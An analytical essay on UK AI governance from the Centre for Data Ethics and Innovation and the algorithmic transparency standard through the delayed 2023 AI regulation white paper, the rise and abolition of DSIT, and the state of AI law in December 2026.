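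Ministerial turnover probably made the decision easier. The three ministers who had made the promise had left DCMS by the end of July 2019, and Whittingdale could reopen the question without contradicting himself. Without an Act, the CDEI depended on the interest of whichever minister held the brief, the weakness that a statutory footing was supposed to remove.

The official's account fits the later years better. Ministers appoint the chair, and two years of interim chairs suggests that the centre was a low priority for them. The brief changed hands repeatedly between July and October 2022, which very likely contributed to the delay. But Dorries and Lopez had been in place for most of the year before, and they did not appoint a permanent chair either.

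### The algorithmic transparency standard

The project closest to the CDEI's original purpose was the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template that public bodies fill in to explain how and why they use an algorithmic tool. They publish the completed records in a searchable online collection. The CDEI developed the standard with the Central Digital and Data Office, then part of the Cabinet Office, and the first version came out in November 2021, two months after Whittingdale's decision. The centre kept working on government algorithms after losing the promise of independence, but it could not make departments take part because the standard was voluntary.

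Few public bodies adopted the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. At its March 2023 meeting, the advisory board urged the government to use its purchasing power to increase adoption. The board member who spoke to The Record was surprised and disappointed that the government did not promote the standard in that month's white paper on AI regulation. By May 2025 there were 59 records, 53 of them published in the previous 12 months, according to the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). That implies only about six were published in the standard's first two and a half years.

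Ministers made the standard compulsory for all government departments on 6 February 2024, according to a later UK government policy paper. An official who worked on the rollout told the Open Government Partnership that this requirement had secured ministerial backing across departments. Results still took time. In a November 2024 Guardian interview, quoted in Burges Salmon's *How is AI being used in UK government*, the Labour technology secretary Peter Kyle admitted that the public sector "hasn't taken seriously enough the need to be transparent" about its algorithms. The increase came once officials were working through departments one group at a time and asking each to list its tools. *Designing transparency for government AI*, published in 2026, puts the total at 125.

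Ministers could have made the standard compulsory at any time after November 2021 without a new law, so the missing Act of Parliament was probably not the main cause of this slow start. A statutory CDEI with the power to request information could have pressed departments earlier, but ministerial turnover may have mattered more. When the order came, Donelan had been responsible for the subject for 17 months, across two departments and a period of leave, longer than most of her predecessors.

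### What remains in 2026

On the day it made the standard compulsory, the government renamed the CDEI the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. DSIT (2024) said the new name reflected the unit's role in developing tools to help organisations adopt AI responsibly. The Committee on Standards in Public Life had wanted the CDEI to look for gaps in regulation across government. DSIT told the committee in *Department for Science, Innovation & Technology input to the Committee on Standards* (2024) that other teams now had this role.

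The unit had about 33 full-time equivalent staff that spring. In January 2025 DSIT split it up (Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (2025), *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology*). The work on public services and algorithmic transparency went to the Government Digital Service. A new AI Opportunities Unit took over AI assurance (checking that systems are trustworthy), and the public attitudes researchers joined a digital inclusion team. The minister Ian Murray later confirmed that DSIT had "disbanded" the unit as a distinct directorate (Murray (2025), in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*).

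The teams moved again when the government abolished DSIT in July 2026. The Government Digital Service went to an enlarged DCMS, while the Cabinet Office took charge of public sector AI adoption, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The transparency standard is therefore probably now with DCMS, where the CDEI began.

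## The white paper on AI regulation and the move out of DCMS

DCMS promised in the National AI Strategy to publish a white paper on AI regulation in early 2022. DSIT eventually published it on 29 March 2023, a year late and seven weeks after taking over AI policy from DCMS.

### The missed dates

| Date | What happened | Secretary of state | Junior minister for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2021 | The strategy promised a white paper in early 2022 | Dorries (a week in post) | Philp (five days) |
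| 25 May 2022 | A minister told the Lords it would come "later this year" | Dorries | Philp |
| 18 July 2022 | DCMS published an interim paper and repeated the promise | Dorries | Collins (ten days) |
| 26 September 2022 | DCMS stopped taking comments on the interim paper | Donelan (20 days) | Collins |
| 31 December 2022 | The second date passed | Donelan | Scully |
| 29 March 2023 | DSIT published the white paper | Donelan | Camrose (three weeks) |

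Dorries and Philp were both still in office when they missed the first date, so the likelier reason for the delay is that the government had not decided on its policy. In the Lords debate of 25 May (Hansard, 2022), Clement-Jones said ministers still seemed to be arguing about whether to regulate AI sector by sector or through rules that applied across sectors. Lord Parkinson more or less confirmed this in his reply for DCMS, saying the government was "considering whether there is a need for a set of cross-cutting principles". That was the main question the white paper had to answer, and the paper was already two months overdue. He gave a new date of "later this year", six weeks before the resignations that brought Johnson down.

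Philp resigned on 7 July, and DCMS published its interim paper 11 days later. His replacement, Collins, knew the department well because he had once chaired the Commons committee that scrutinises it. But officials must have largely written the paper before he arrived, so he can have had little influence on it. The accompanying statement, UK Parliament's *A pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022), promised a full white paper "later in the year", much as Parkinson had in May.

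DCMS gave experts and companies ten weeks to comment. By the end of that period, Truss had replaced Johnson as prime minister and Donelan had replaced Dorries as secretary of state. A month later, Sunak replaced Truss, and Scully replaced Collins as the junior minister for tech and the digital economy.

### From six principles to five

The policy changed little from one minister to the next. In his September 2021 speech, Philp had said he would rather use existing structures than build new ones, and Collins took the same position in July 2022. The UK government's *UK sets out proposals for new AI rulebook to unleash innovation* contrasted this approach with the European Union's AI Act, which it described as giving responsibility to a central regulatory body. Britain would leave AI to its existing regulators, such as Ofcom for communications and the Financial Conduct Authority for finance.

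These regulators would work from six principles. Companies that develop or use AI would have to:

- use it safely
- make sure it is technically secure and works as designed
- make it appropriately transparent and explainable
- consider fairness
- identify a legal person (a human being or an organisation) responsible for it
- make clear how people can challenge a decision or seek redress

The press release was less clear about how binding the principles would be. It first said that regulators "must apply" them, then that ministers would ask regulators to interpret them and would encourage "lighter touch options" such as guidance and voluntary measures. The second description was closer to the proposal, which did not involve a new law at first.

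Donelan's white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, set out five principles. DSIT combined the first two earlier principles into "safety, security and robustness" and replaced the one on identifying a responsible legal person with a broader principle of accountability and governance. The principles of transparency, fairness and redress were largely unchanged. Existing regulators would still apply the principles, initially without new legislation.

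Two additions in the white paper mattered more. It gave central government some of the work of coordinating regulators, including monitoring risks across the economy and checking whether the system worked. The Alan Turing Institute had published a report on the same day as the interim paper, finding that regulators needed to coordinate better. DSIT also said it expected to place a legal duty on regulators to have due regard to the principles, after a trial period and when parliamentary time allowed. Ministers had made the CDEI a similar promise in 2018, with a similar condition.

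After OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the white paper also had to deal with foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that other companies build products on. These models do not belong to any one sector, so they fit badly into a system of sector regulators. DSIT recognised the problem but thought it too early for specific rules.

Most of the 2023 white paper followed the 2021 strategy. Four junior ministers and two secretaries of state had handled the policy, and none seems to have tried to change its direction.

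### Why it took so long

If the first deadline was the end of March 2022, the white paper was 363 days late:

98 + 112 + 153 = 363

For the first 98 days of the delay, Dorries and Philp were both still in post. The next 112 days, from Philp's resignation to Scully's appointment, include all the upheaval. Donelan was in office throughout the last 153 days, and Scully was responsible for AI until Viscount Camrose took over on 7 March, three weeks before publication. Less than a third of the delay fell in the months of upheaval, although the effects of upheaval can last longer.

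Johnson stayed on as caretaker prime minister from 7 July until his party had chosen a successor, and brought Warman back to the department for that period. A caretaker government keeps things running but avoids major new decisions. In his Institute for Government interview, Warman said that other caretaker ministers had found this frustrating, but he mostly had not. It was a quiet summer with Parliament away, and he was working with senior officials who already trusted him. He also took back his earlier national security work so that nobody else would have to "relearn who the players were".

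Warman was also responsible for the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, which DCMS had introduced on the same day as the interim AI paper, but he felt unable to take it forward. MPs were due to hold their first full debate on the bill on 5 September, the day the Conservatives announced their new leader. Warman had warned a couple of times that the debate would not happen, because any new prime minister would want to say "This is my government, my programme". Officials prepared for it anyway, and the government cancelled it on the day. MPs did not debate a reworked version of the bill until April 2023.

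The data bill shows that changing the prime minister can stop a policy even when the responsible minister is ready to go ahead. The white paper faced the same problem in September and again in October, because it needed agreement from several departments and Downing Street, and many of the people who had to agree were new. Donelan kept her job when Truss fell, but she had to work with a new prime minister and a partly new cabinet.

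Warman estimated, as mentioned earlier, that a reshuffle loses about a month while a new minister learns the basics. On that rough measure, the arrival of Donelan, Collins and Scully lost two or three months at most, since Collins already knew the field and some of the learning overlapped. Warman also described effects that are harder to measure. Work also stops before a reshuffle, because neither ministers nor civil servants know who will be in charge. Policies can also take longer than ministers stay in office. His own broadband programme took his whole ministerial career to get from a first suggestion to work on the ground. He advises new ministers to assume they will lose the job in the next reshuffle, so that they move as fast as they reasonably can. This is sensible advice for a minister, though it could lead people to neglect anything that takes years.

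The Online Safety Bill stalled in the Commons when Johnson resigned, and Donelan spent much of that autumn rewriting its most disputed parts. She also reopened the data bill. The white paper did not need time in Parliament, but it needed the same ministers as these bills and some of the same officials.

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a month before the second deadline, and a paper on regulating AI that ignored it would have looked out of date. That same month, the chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, asked the government's chief scientific adviser, Sir Patrick Vallance, to review the regulation of new technologies. Vallance's report on digital technology came out on 15 March 2023, and DSIT used it in the white paper two weeks later. Both are good reasons for the last few months of delay, but neither explains why ministers missed the first deadline.

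DCMS's review of gambling law had a similar history. It began in December 2020. Philp left proposals with Downing Street when he resigned, and its white paper did not come out until April 2023.

Indecision about the policy probably caused the first delay, and the fall of two prime ministers probably caused much of the second. The turnover of ministers at DCMS made the delays somewhat worse, but nearly all of that turnover resulted from the fall of the prime ministers, so the two effects are hard to separate.

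### Sunak's new department

On 7 February 2023 Sunak broke up BEIS and combined its science and research work with the digital side of DCMS in a new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). He wanted to make Britain a "global science and technology superpower by 2030", and thought a single department would give that aim more attention. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the Institute for Government, Dunlop calls the creation of DSIT a rare example of a reorganisation with clear logic. Businesses and scientists welcomed it. Dorries objected to the change, which left her old department with culture, media and sport.

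The main effect of the reorganisation on AI policy was to end its division between DCMS and BEIS, so the Office for AI now answered to one secretary of state. Sunak initially kept the same ministers. Donelan, who had been in charge of digital policy for five months, became the first head of DSIT, and Scully moved with her. DSIT published the white paper within 50 days, although the reorganisation could easily have delayed it again.

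Technology policy now had its own department, but Dunlop notes that DSIT struggled at first to exert much influence across government.

### Later ministers and the AI bill

Not counting Chloe Smith's maternity cover, DSIT had three secretaries of state in 41 months: Donelan, Peter Kyle and Liz Kendall. They averaged almost 14 months each, compared with ten at DCMS. Responsibility for AI also became easier to trace, because junior ministers now had AI in their job titles. Camrose was the first, in March 2023, followed by Feryal Clark in 2024 and Kanishka Narayan in September 2025.

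The legal duty that DSIT had expected to place on regulators did not become law before the Conservatives lost the July 2024 election. Labour had instead promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, and repeated the promise in the King's Speech that month. Kyle did not introduce a bill. By mid-2025 he was planning a broader one that would also cover copyright, which delayed it further. The King's Speech of May 2026 did not include an AI bill.

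Peers asked why in a debate on 4 June, reported in Hansard (2026). Clement-Jones called it "a manifesto commitment abandoned without explanation". Baroness Lloyd, replying for the government, said AI is a general-purpose technology and existing regulators understand their sectors best, so the government would regulate most AI systems "at the point of use". In January it had written to 19 regulators to ask each for a plan to enable safe innovation with AI.

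Philp could have given the same answer in 2021, and Lord Harper, a former Conservative minister, noted that his own government had favoured existing regulators. But that answer does not address Labour's original promise. Lord Watson, a Labour peer, pointed out that the most serious risks can arise while a company is developing a model, before any sector regulator is involved. Lord Holmes, a Conservative, asked who would act in areas with no competent regulator.

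Labour had a large majority and enough time to pass a short bill, but chose to wait. Kyle had been in post for more than a year when he left, so ministerial turnover is not a convincing explanation here either.

Lord Tarassenko warned that a future government could repurpose or close the AI Security Institute overnight, a problem familiar from the history of the CDEI. Sunak had founded the institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It had tested over 30 models and had unusually close access to the leading companies, but it was still only a unit within DSIT. Tarassenko wanted an Act of Parliament to make it independent. Less than two months later, DSIT had ceased to exist, though the institute remained.

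### Burnham abolishes DSIT

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and broke up the department within days. Kendall left the government. Narayan became a minister of state in both the Cabinet Office and the enlarged business department, and the UK government's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) specified that he would attend Cabinet. Attending is one step below full membership, but no previous AI minister had done so. Narayan called it "a sign of [Burnham's] deep commitment to AI's importance" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister*).

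Ministers argued that technology was not a separate sector of the economy and that every department should work on it. The government moved AI strategy and the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office and created an AI Taskforce to lead overall strategy from the centre. In the Lords, Baroness Anderson promised "a more coherent, agile and effective government framework", according to City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’*.

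Dunlop called the change a mistake because DSIT had just got through the disruption of being set up and would now be disrupted again, at a cost that can reach hundreds of millions of pounds. Narayan had responsibilities in two departments, neither of which contained the Government Digital Service, whose staff include the government's own AI developers. Dunlop also doubted that moving AI to the centre would speed up its use in public services, since the digital service had struggled to modernise government when it was in the Cabinet Office. He argued that Burnham could have given DSIT more support if he thought it was too weak.

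Events in the first months partly supported the critics. On 11 September, Koopman (2026) reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* that ministers had still not decided which department would take a "small number of policy areas", and that some staff did not know where they would work. The business department was responsible for AI investment and infrastructure. Lisa Nandy's DCMS was responsible for cyber security, digital skills and oversight of the technology sector, as well as football, gambling and museums. The prime minister's office and the Treasury were to share a new AI Economics Institute.

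Responsibility for AI is nearly as scattered as it was in 2020, when Dinenage and Solloway tried to explain the arrangement to the Lords. The main difference is that the government now has an AI minister who attends Cabinet and a taskforce for the overall strategy. Lord Vallance, who stepped down as science minister in July, chairs the taskforce. It resembles the Cabinet committee on AI that the Lords asked for in 2020.

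### The position in December 2026

The UK still has no general AI law. According to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), the government proposed a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in October that would give it broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The following month, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in the country's protections, including the lack of a legal right to access models and of a power to stop a dangerous one. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, had complained in 2018 that the CDEI had no basis in law.

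On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law to slow or regulate the most advanced AI, and opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release. His main argument was that companies might respond by withholding their newest models from Britain (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*). Officials also feared that a new regulator could cause the AI Security Institute to lose its early access to American systems.

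The risk is real because the institute depends on the companies' cooperation. But the argument is hard to reconcile with the October clause, which would let the government require the kind of access that Reynolds wants to keep voluntary. Byrne answered that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.
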